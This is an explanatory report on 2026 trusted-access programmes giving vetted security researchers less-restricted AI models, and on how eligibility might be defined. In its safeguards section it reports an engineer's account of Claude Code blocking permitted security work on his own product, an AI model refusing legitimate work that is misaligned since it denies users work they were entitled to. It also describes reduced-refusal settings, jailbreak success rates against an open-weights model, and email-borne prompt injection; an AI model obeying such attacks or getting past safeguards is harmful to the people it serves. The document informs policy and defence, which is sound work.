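# Who counts as a security researcher for AI lab access programmes, and how eligibility rules for maintainers affect defence

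## Why the most capable models for finding software flaws are restricted

In a trusted-access programme, an AI company gives vetted users a restricted model, or a public model that refuses less, for security work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both launched such programmes in 2026. Their newest models can find flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them, and neither company has wanted to give that ability in full to every customer at once. Each has had to decide who gets it, and the usual answer is "security researchers" or "defenders". But security research is not a licensed profession. A security researcher is anyone who looks for, tests or analyses flaws in software or systems, including both salaried testers at banks and hobbyists. Much of the dispute over these programmes is about whom the term should cover.

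AI models have only recently become this good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of the company's first access programme of this kind, described flaws found by an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering. Anthropic kept it off general sale because the company did not yet have safeguards (trained refusals and automatic filters) that could reliably catch the most dangerous outputs.

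### From discovery to an installed fix

After a flaw is found, several people have to act before anyone is safer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case that covers most of these steps. OpenAI's staff used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The model found that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could come out as a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly treat the position as inside the list and leave out the check that normally catches such errors. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the list.

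A suspected flaw may be harmless in practice, so the finder next tries to build a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw and shows what an attacker would gain. Here the model found a second flaw, and together the two allowed an escape from the V8 heap sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from corrupted memory. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the result and reported it privately to Google. Google fixed the compiler flaw and gave it the identifier CVE-2026-15903 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

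OpenAI's account ends with the fix, but each computer stays vulnerable until someone installs the repaired browser. On company machines, an administrator usually has to do this alongside other work.

In the V8 case one company found, proved and reported the flaw, and another fixed it. Often more people take part. An independent researcher looks for flaws on their own initiative. A bug bounty hunter does so for a reward that the software's owner has promised for valid reports. A testing firm attacks a client's systems under contract, with the client's permission. All of them can find a flaw and prove it, but they generally cannot repair it in the product. That power belongs to the vendor for commercial software and, for open-source software, to a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project and publish its releases. The operator, the organisation that runs the software,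 such as a hospital or a water company, then installs the fix. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that network and security providers can deploy filtering rules that blunt likely attacks before every affected system has the fix.

The maintainer's step is under particular strain. Before fixing anything, a maintainer has to triage the incoming reports, sorting real from false and urgent from minor. A member of the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day on average. The reports were also better than ever, which makes them harder to dismiss. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly placed the bottleneck at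 verifying, disclosing and patching. This matters for eligibility because giving a model to more finders lengthens a maintainer's queue unless some of them also help to clear it.

Secrecy protects users between the report of a flaw and its fix. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes it after a fix or an agreed time. Until then the flaw is under embargo, and only a chosen group knows about it. In April Anthropic handled its many unfixed findings by publishing a cryptographic hash of the details, a fingerprint that does not reveal the text but can later prove that the company had it on that date. Embargoes also leave operators outside the group unable to take precautions, because they have not heard of the flaw. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had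 changed its programme so that partners could share findings with outside security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, within the norms of responsible disclosure. Outsiders could then learn of flaws that partners had found with the model, but still could not use the model themselves.

### Why the wording of a request is not enough

Security work is dual-use when it helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to fix the code would type this, but so would an attacker who has copied someone else's code and wants a way to break in.

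Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 honest programmers and ten thieves all send this same request. A filter that uses only the text can block everyone, allow everyone, or block some of the requests. If it blocks half, it will on average stop five thieves and 495 programmers. No setting does better, because both groups sent the same text. A check on the person adds information that the request doesn't contain. If nine in ten programmers and two in ten thieves pass the check, the programme serves 891 programmers and two thieves.

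Real requests are usually longer than one sentence, which makes them easier to filter. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as an instruction to steal passwords, whoever asks. Filtering is harder when an honest task and a hostile one share most of their steps. In OpenAI's own demonstration from May, someone asks for a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender might want one to confirm that a patch works. The public GPT‑5.5 refused and offered a version scanner instead. The same model, set up for vetted users, wrote and documented the exploit. It declined to run the exploit against a live address, and only the more specialised GPT‑5.5‑Cyber did so, against a test server.

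"Reduced refusals" refers to settings like these, in which safeguards block less dual-use work for approved users. Anthropic measured the effect in October using ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of approved access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the next level up, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The same model's usefulness for these tasks therefore depended heavily on the user's access level. However, the test measures attack exercises, and the many blocks at the lowest approved level are largely intended. It doesn't measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

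Even with its filters off, a model may refuse a request because it was trained to. In August OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The general-purpose GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on, and 2.0% in the version for approved defenders, which has no filters. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For this kind of work, approval therefore changes very little unless it includes access to a model trained to refuse less.

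*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry first-hand account from November by techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes how these blocks affect a user. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. It found one flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards ended the work. The engineer had run into the same problem earlier, when trying to find out whether attackers could adapt a publicly available exploit to attack the engineer's own services. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, a German trade article on the case, points out that Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on systems one owns. The filter blocked permitted work because it cannot identify a project's owner. Cornelißen also notes that this is one person's experience and that the engineer does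 not name the Claude model involved.

The case fits awkwardly with what Anthropic tells its customers. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying that anyone can use its public models for "vulnerability finding in owned source code". Yet Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on those models "block most cyber work", and concedes that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Both statements can be accurate, but the first is hard to apply because the code itself seldom shows whether the user owns it.

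Better filters might one day make vetting unnecessary. In June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards both strong and precise enough for a model like Mythos. OpenAI gave a slightly different reason for vetting users. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. OpenAI also wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A company that vets applicants still makes some of those decisions. OpenAI's answer was to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

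### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI acted first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. OpenAI described the scheme as based on identity and trust, with an invitation-only route for researchers who needed a more permissive model. It also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.

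Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed on 7 April and was much narrower. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A week later, OpenAI announced it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of its general model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5‑Cyber on 7 May, at first only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

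By then the two companies had restricted models of similar strength in different ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* cites a British government test in which GPT‑5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two runs out of ten, and Mythos in three. OpenAI sold GPT‑5.5 to the public with its safeguards on and vetted those who wanted them loosened, while Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public entirely. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that capability alone did not determine how tightly a company restricted access.

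On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, with power, water and healthcare better represented. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing then had around 200 members, but Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

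By then OpenAI had divided its programme into access tiers, each with its own permitted work and requirements. It added tiers in April, and in May it listed three levels, from the public GPT‑5.5 up to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. On 10 August it introduced two new tiers under Daybreak, its wider security initiative, one for general defensive work and one for its specialised cyber models. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had reduced refusals on Anthropic's less powerful models. The merged programme has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest.

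A competitor had meanwhile weakened the case for holding models back. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that restriction was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable. By the time they published on 29 September, they judged that comparable models had arrived. GLM‑5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own, and its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in that comparison, but the finding about GLM‑5.3 also counts against Anthropic's own restrictions. In June the company had expected many other developers to reach the level of Mythos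 within six to twelve months, and the first openly downloadable model to do so took less than four.

### Admitting the wrong person, excluding the right one

An eligibility rule can fail by admitting someone who then does harm, or by excluding someone who would have done useful defensive work. A fair judgement of a programme has to weigh both errors. In the invented example above, the rule admitted two thieves and excluded 99 honest programmers. Asking for more proof would admit fewer thieves but exclude more honest programmers, so reducing both errors requires better evidence about applicants.

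The harm from admitting an attacker or excluding a defender depends on what models they can get elsewhere. techtipsy argues that criminals need nobody's approval because they use models without safeguards. To the extent that this is right, an attacker gains little from being admitted, so strict vetting prevents little harm. But the argument holds only for tasks that a freely available model does about as well as the restricted one. Where the restricted model is clearly better, either mistake does real damage.

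Wrongly excluding someone is also harder to notice than wrongly approving someone. An attack by an approved user may come to light and embarrass the company that approved the account, but a flaw that nobody looked for goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Some of the people a rule keeps out never apply. The engineer in the November case read the requirements, objected to handing over a passport and giving up control of data retention, and, according to Cornelißen, finished the security review with GLM‑5.3.

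## Defining a security researcher by conduct, credentials or responsibility for code

The engineer in the November case was looking for flaws in their own product so they could fix them. Whether that makes someone a security researcher depends on the definition. The engineer qualifies if the test is conduct, meaning that the person looks for flaws in good faith and avoids harm. If the test is credentials, such as a security qualification or a job at a security firm, a product engineer probably doesn't qualify. A third test is track record, such as CVE entries crediting the person as the finder, which many product engineers don't have. The engineer does qualify under a fourth test, responsibility for the code, which covers the maintainers who repair software and the operators who run it.

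Definitions based on conduct have the most developed wording of the four, because researchers have long risked prosecution for ordinary work, and lawmakers and prosecutors have had to write down which acts they would exempt from prosecution.

### Good faith in US law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who unlocks a car's program to inspect it can break the law without copying anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, can exempt particular uses. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, reproduces the 2018 exemption for security research. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorised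 the work. The researcher must bypass the lock solely for security research and must not break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

The exemption defines good-faith security research in a passage that the security company Rapid7 (2018) reprinted. The researcher must access a program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in an environment designed to avoid harm. They must use what they learn primarily to make the class of device that runs the program, or the people who use it, safer.

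Before the 2018 decision, the computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to remove the limits on which devices counted, the requirement for a "controlled environment", the condition about other laws and the word "solely". The 2018 text dropped the list of device types and the word "controlled", but kept "solely" and the condition about other laws. "Solely" is awkward because few people have only one motive. A strict reader could disqualify a bug bounty hunter who also wants the fee, or an academic who also wants to publish.

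In 2021 the Copyright Office dropped the condition about other laws, although those laws still apply to researchers. GitHub welcomed the new rule in *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) as broad enough to cover privacy research and probing code that a developer's own product depends on.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises a different problem because it punishes unauthorised access to a computer, whether or not anyone bypasses a lock. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time that good-faith research should not lead to charges under the Act, according to its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide for researchers, traces the policy's wording to the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation.

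The policy itself, the US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, extends the definition from programs to computers and online services. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research. Looking for holes in order to extort the owner is not good faith under the policy, even if the person calls it research. The protection is limited because good faith is only one of eight factors that prosecutors consider, and a defendant cannot enforce the policy in court. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue.

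### The unfinished reform in Britain

British researchers have less protection than this. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and contains no defence for research. The Record's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting mechanism leaves researchers open to prosecution* reported that people who follow the Home Office's guidance on reporting flaws could still be prosecuted for finding them.

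As of early December 2026, the government has promised reform but not legislated. In December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis pledged a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. In a Commons committee in February, the opposition proposed requiring ministers to review the need for such a defence within a year of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The King's Speech in May placed reform of the 1990 act in a separate National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that ministers had published no draft and left the scope of any defence open.

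About a week later The Record, citing people briefed on the plans, reported that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Scanning shows which services a machine exposes, and sometimes whether they look out of date, but it does not prove that an attacker could get in.

In May the government expected to introduce the bill before the end of the year, but on 26 November Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, wrote that it was now expected next year. On 3 December Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, still described it as forthcoming.

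The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, has drafted a wider legal defence for people whose work does more good than harm, who take reasonable steps to limit the risks and who act with honest intent. Its fourth principle, competence, adds qualifications to what is otherwise a test of conduct. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) contrasts Britain with Portugal, which changed its law in 2025. Portuguese researchers escape punishment if they act only to find flaws and report them immediately. They must not install malware or knock systems offline, and within ten days of the fix they must delete any data they obtained. Most of these conditions are easier to check than a person's primary purpose.

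### Judging past acts and predicting future ones

A prosecutor applies these definitions after the act, when there is evidence of what the person accessed, what damage followed, and whether the person reported the flaw or demanded money. A lab has to decide on an application before the work begins, based only on the applicant's past and a promise about future conduct.

The legal definitions also apply too late, because they concern access to a program or a computer. An attacker who asks a model for an exploit and tries it on a spare laptop may not yet have touched anyone else's machine. The lab has to decide at that point, when attacker and defender may both be acting lawfully.

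The consequences of a mistake also differ. A wrongful prosecution can put an innocent person in prison, which is a good reason to demand strong proof, while a wrongful refusal takes away a tool. If a lab approves the wrong person, they keep any exploit they obtained even after the lab closes their account. A lab can therefore reasonably ask applicants for more than an absence of evidence against them. However, a prosecutor handles one defendant at a time and answers to a court, while a lab can use a form to turn away thousands of people.

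The conduct rules still work as conditions of use. A programme can require approved users to test only systems they own or have permission to test, to report what they find and to avoid damage. It can remove users who break these rules, but it can observe only part of what users do. Its logs may show a request for malware without showing whether the user later reported the flaw to the vendor.

Outsiders also mistake honest security research for crime. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after someone wrongly linked his research to WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak (retold in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). A lab that monitors its users for suspicious behaviour can make the same mistake.

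A pseudonymous researcher is a hard case for a definition by conduct. Suppose someone has reported serious flaws under an invented name for ten years and has never caused harm. None of the legal definitions above requires a real name, so this person is a security researcher in good standing. The record is also decent evidence of how the person will behave in future, as long as the same person still controls the name. But a lab's main penalty is removal, and someone removed under one invented name can apply again under another. A lab may be able to tolerate that risk if it is only modestly reducing a model's refusals. If the model writes complete exploits, the lab would want somebody, perhaps a bounty platform that pays the researcher, to know who the person is.

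### Credentials and the exploit seller

A lab can check a researcher's credentials before any work starts, but not their future conduct. Employment gives the lab more control than an individual's certificate does, because the lab can sign a contract with the employer, require it to supervise its staff, and withdraw access from all of them if one misuses it.

However, a good employer in this sense may make software users less safe. Some companies find flaws, write reliable exploits and sell them to governments, which use them to break into phones and computers. An exploit keeps its value only while the flaw stays unfixed, so the seller has a reason not to tell the vendor. The seller may be a registered company with lawful customers, and its employees may have clean records and every relevant certificate, so they would easily pass a test of credentials.

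The Justice Department's definition would be much harder to satisfy. It requires researchers to use their findings primarily to promote the security of the affected devices or the people who use them, and a secret sale leaves those people exposed. A seller who fails the definition can't rely on the allowance for research, though that alone doesn't make the sale a crime. Supporters of the trade argue that police and intelligence agencies need exploits to pursue dangerous people. A lab that agreed would be running its programme for law enforcement or espionage as well as defence, and it should tell applicants and the public that.

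Some exploit sellers instead supply companies that want to test their own networks, often with exploits for flaws that already have fixes. To tell the two kinds of seller apart, the lab has to examine the firm's conduct by asking what its customers do with the product and whether the software vendor hears about the flaw.

Credential requirements also exclude many people who do security research. Steelwise's *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't*, a blog post by a small British consultancy, says the planned UK legal defence would leave out bug bounty hunters, academics and hobbyists. The evidence is thin because no draft law exists yet, but any access programme that required a security employer would exclude the same people.

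### Track record and the skilled student

A track record of credited findings gives a lab some evidence of both skill and past conduct. Each credit means the person found a real flaw and, in most cases, dealt with the vendor properly, since vendors tend to credit people who report to them privately.

A student who does well in hacking competitions but has never published a finding may be more capable than many people with a long list of credited findings. If the programme requires a record, the student has to build one without the model, while competing with people who already have access to it. The longer the requirement stays in place, the more the approved group will consist of people who were established before the programme began.

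Competition results or a supervisor's reference could substitute for the missing record, though application reviewers would have more work to do. A supervisor also gives the programme someone to contact if something goes wrong, which a list of credits does not.

Credits have other weaknesses as a measure. Someone who finds ten minor flaws in neglected software earns more credits than someone who finds one serious flaw in a browser. Contract testers usually can't publish what they find. Public models can now find many flaws unaided, so a newcomer can collect credits without much understanding, which makes each credit weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago.

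This definition especially disadvantages maintainers, because public credit for a flaw normally goes to the person who found it. A maintainer may have confirmed a hundred reports and written a hundred fixes without being credited with any discoveries.

### Responsibility and the untrained maintainer

Responsibility is the only one of the four definitions that is based on the ability to make software safer. A volunteer who maintains a small library for reading image files and has never studied security would fail most tests of credentials or track record. Yet the volunteer knows the code, can judge whether a proposed change will break something, and can publish the repaired version, which most people who find vulnerabilities can't do.

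A criterion based on responsibility for code also helps labs establish ownership, which filters handle badly, because an open-source project's public history generally shows who accepts changes and publishes releases. A lab could use that history to approve a maintainer for work on one named project without judging the person's general expertise.

A lack of training is still a problem, because the volunteer might accept a false finding, or fix one path to a flaw and leave another open. They might also paste a working exploit into the project's public discussion page and end the embargo by accident. Some instruction, or an experienced partner, would reduce these risks. Restricting the maintainer to their own project also has a drawback, because a flaw that affects it may be in a library it uses.

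Authority over a project does not prove good faith. In 2024 it emerged that someone using the name Jia Tan had planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, after contributing to it for more than two years and becoming a maintainer. A programme that defined researchers by their responsibility for code would have admitted Jia Tan. Access to a restricted model might have added little to the harm Jia Tan could already do to xz, but it would have added more if it had covered other people's software too.

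Operators fit the definition less clearly. A hospital's system administrator can't repair a vulnerable program, but has to find the exposed machines and confirm that the fix works on them. This may require a test exploit, but rarely a model that discovers unknown flaws. If "responsible for code" includes everyone who runs software, it includes nearly every organisation, and a lab still needs another way to choose among them, such as how many people depend on the system.

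### People who test the AI itself

Some researchers test AI models instead of using them to test other software. For example, they look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The company that controls their access also owns the model they test, so it has an interest in how many faults they find and what they publish. Access with reduced refusals doesn't suit this work, because researchers need the safeguards switched on to test them. Harmless jailbreak attempts also look like hostile ones in the company's logs.

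Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that companies' terms of service and account bans were discouraging researchers from testing AI systems. They proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, which would protect these researchers from losing their accounts.

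The second commitment is harder to keep. A company can judge good faith after the fact when it decides whether to sue, but an automatic system may close the account before anyone makes that judgement. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. They also objected to policies in which the company alone decides who has acted in good faith. Advance approval makes credentials matter again and favours people backed by a university. Anyone can appeal, but only after the suspension has interrupted their work.

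They considered companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute because these reach few people and let the company choose the researchers. Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), asking for standard reports of AI flaws and for disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection. They also asked for a way to share reports between developers, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

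The legal definitions help these researchers only in part. Under US Department of Justice policy, prosecutors won't charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of a publicly available web service. That covers many jailbreak tests. But once a company has clearly revoked permission, for instance in a written demand to stop that the person has read and understood, the department treats further access as unauthorised. A banned researcher who opens a new account to finish a study therefore has less protection under the policy than one who only broke the terms. In 2024 the Copyright Office also declined to exempt research on generative AI from section 1201. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the platforms' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption would not change.

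So most of the protection has to come from the companies. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from conflicting terms of service. This covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If a company builds a chatbot on another firm's model, its consent doesn't bind the firm that made the model.

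The labs' cyber programmes may not cover jailbreak research. OpenAI and Anthropic describe these programmes as covering work on software and networks, such as finding flaws, proving exploits and analysing compiled programs. They have handled jailbreak research separately, as when Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks in 2024. A researcher with permission to write exploits shouldn't assume that it extends to attacking the model's own filters. Some work tests both a client's software and the model inside it, such as checking whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack the client's AI assistant. A programme should state in advance whether it allows such tests.

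### Matching the definition to the purpose

The four hard cases come out differently under each definition.

| Applicant | Conduct | Credentials or employer | Track record | Responsibility for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous researcher | In, if past acts are sound | Usually out | In, if the name has credited findings | Out, unless they maintain a project |
| Skilled student | In | Out, unless a university vouches | Out at first | Out |
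| Employee of a firm that sells exploits | Depends on what buyers do with them | In | Often out, since the findings stay secret | Out |
| Maintainer with no security training | In | Out | Usually out | In |

Credentials make most sense as a requirement for users who will test other people's systems. A bank that hires a testing firm wants a contract, insurance and a named company it can hold responsible, and a lab can rely on the same arrangements. Volunteer maintainers rarely have any of these, so a programme that requires credentials from every applicant will shut out many of the people who write the fixes. Those maintainers may still benefit if approved firms send them good reports, preferably with patches.

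Selecting people by track record suits a programme that aims to find difficult new flaws. It should also spare maintainers some bad reports, because people with a history of valid findings are less likely to send false ones. But maintainers who don't qualify will receive reports produced with a model they can't use to check them. More maintainers will qualify if the programme counts confirmed reports and accepted fixes towards a person's record.

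If the aim is to get flaws repaired, responsibility for the code is the better starting point for deciding who qualifies. Maintainers gain the most from this definition because they can examine a report with the same kind of model that produced it. But companies that depend on a volunteer's code could come to expect faster fixes because the volunteer has the model, and attackers would have one more reason to steal the volunteer's account.

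Conduct is too weak on its own to select users for the strongest models, because anyone can promise to behave well. A standard of conduct works better as a rule for everyone after admission, however they qualified, and as the basis of a safe harbour for people who test AI. For lower-risk help, such as reviewing code and writing patches, a promise and a clean history may be enough. Maintainers could then get access without a certificate or a list of discoveries, but so could the many new finders whose reports add to maintainers' queues.

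## How earlier vulnerability-sharing schemes chose their members

Long before AI labs began vetting users, software companies and volunteers had to decide who should hear about a flaw before the public did. The linux-distros mailing list and Microsoft's Active Protections Program give their members early details of unpublished flaws. Apple's Security Research Device Program lends researchers specially unlocked iPhones. The CVE Program authorises organisations to issue CVE identifiers. Each scheme has written rules on who can join and what members must do in return, and some have run long enough to have had public failures.

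### The linux-distros mailing list

A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other open-source programs and ships updates for all of them. A flaw in a shared program therefore affects many distributions. If one distribution publishes its fix early, attackers can study the fix and attack users of the others. The private linux-distros mailing list lets the distributions' security teams prepare their fixes together.

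Openwall, a security project with its own distribution, runs the list. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 member distributions, plus four other systems, including FreeBSD and NetBSD, on a slightly wider list. An applicant must maintain a Unix-like system with users outside its own organisation and show at least a year of public security fixes, each released within ten days of the flaw becoming public. Openwall's reason for the ten-day limit is that a distribution that is slow to fix flaws gains little from a week's notice. A distribution that only rebuilds another's packages must explain how early notice would speed up its own releases.

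Someone must also vouch for at least one member of the applicant's team. The person vouching can be someone already on the private list, or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on oss-security, the public list for discussing flaws in open-source software. Once admitted, the team member can vouch for colleagues.

Anyone on oss-security can join the discussion of an application. In April 2014 the list's moderator, Alexander Peslyak, who posts as Solar Designer, admitted Amazon Linux and turned down Qlustar, a small distribution for computing clusters. He gave Qlustar reasons it could act on, which few refused applicants to any scheme get. Replying for Qlustar in *Request for linux-distros list membership*, Roland (2014) said the reasoning was fair and that Qlustar might reapply when it met more of the criteria.

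Members receive encrypted reports of unpublished flaws, each with a proposed publication date no more than 14 days away, though Openwall prefers less than seven. Members may tell only colleagues who need to know, and may not warn customers or include an unexplained fix in an update. If information leaks, the member responsible must tell the list immediately and investigate. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it too.

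Members are also expected to do work for the list. Red Hat has the main responsibility for proposing fixes, Ubuntu for testing patches, and Amazon for watching public channels for leaks. Assigning these jobs also shows which members are still active. But several backup jobs are vacant, including the one for developing fixes, even though some of the largest computing companies are members.

Openwall has no set procedure for expelling a member, but inactivity can end someone's access. In *independent volunteers on distros list*, Solar Designer (2019) announced the removal of Tavis Ormandy and Jason Donenfeld, two well-known researchers who had joined as individual volunteers and had since become too busy to help. Nobody had accused them of wrongdoing, but they no longer had a task that required the information.

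The list's moderator, Peslyak, also considered its size in a message he signed "Alexander" (Alexander, 2015). He compared telling the 10% of distributions that might serve 90% of users with telling all of them, which could raise the risk of a leak tenfold. The list had never excluded a distribution for having few users, though he was open to changing that. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a particular secret (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among *n* members would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 21% for 24 members and 87% for 200.

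AI has put the list under more strain. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports from January to October, with three in January and 22 in October. The median embargo was 6.7 days. Some lasted well beyond the 14-day limit, although in a few of those cases a fix had already appeared elsewhere. The longest embargo lasted almost 58 days, for a report that ended up on the public list labelled "AI slop".

Other embargoes failed within hours. On 7 May someone reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine running any major Linux distribution, and asked for five days of secrecy. The details were public within about four hours. A week later, the embargo on another kernel flaw reported to the list lasted less than three and a half hours instead of the planned six days.

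Some kernel developers have concluded that such lists no longer work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, called all early-disclosure lists "leaks" and asked why governments would otherwise allow them to exist. He also asked whether the whole world should be on a notification list, given that open-source software runs the world. He inferred the leaks from governments' motives and didn't identify a particular one. His second question is harder to dismiss, because no short list can include everyone who depends on Linux.

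Releasing a fix straight away, with unneeded details removed from its notes, requires no membership rules, but it leaves even trustworthy defenders to work out for themselves which updates are urgent. In a reply in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) quotes an exchange in which the kernel developer Willy Tarreau described this approach. Yves-Alexis Perez, of Debian's security team, objected that distributions then overlook important fixes because they cannot study every change to every project.

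### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then target machines whose owners have not updated. Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security companies advance details so that their products can block such attacks from the first day.

Microsoft requires members to sell products or services that actively protect its customers, and to build those protections themselves. Products that only detect attacks don't qualify. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that they can keep Microsoft's data safe and declare any obligation to report flaws to others. Microsoft rejects companies that make attack tools, including tools for penetration testing, so many of the testing firms that an AI lab might count as defenders would be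 ineligible.

Microsoft publishes its membership criteria but makes decisions "in its sole discretion". Applicants do not need an outsider to vouch for them, and their applications are not discussed in public.

Microsoft's programme has four tiers. The lowest gives six hours' notice and the next gives 24. Experienced partners that share threat data can get five days. Microsoft invites a few highly trusted companies to the fourth tier, where they test its guidance before others receive it. A table in the programme's description puts all newcomers in the six-hour tier, but the text beneath it reserves that tier for companies subject to mandatory disclosure laws and starts all other newcomers at 24 hours.

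Partners receive technical details and sometimes proof-of-concept code. Ten days after each release, they must give Microsoft feedback on this information. After 30 days, they must report which flaws their products covered and supply data from the protections in use. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that don't meet these requirements. These reports come closer to measuring a defensive outcome than anything required under the other three schemes, though data on attacks blocked for one company's customers doesn't measure how many machines remain unpatched.

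Microsoft confirmed a breach in 2012. On 13 March it released MS12-020, a fix for a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) reported that code that could crash unpatched machines was public by 15 March and appeared to match what the company had shared with its partners. Microsoft had not seen public code that would let an attacker run programs on those machines.

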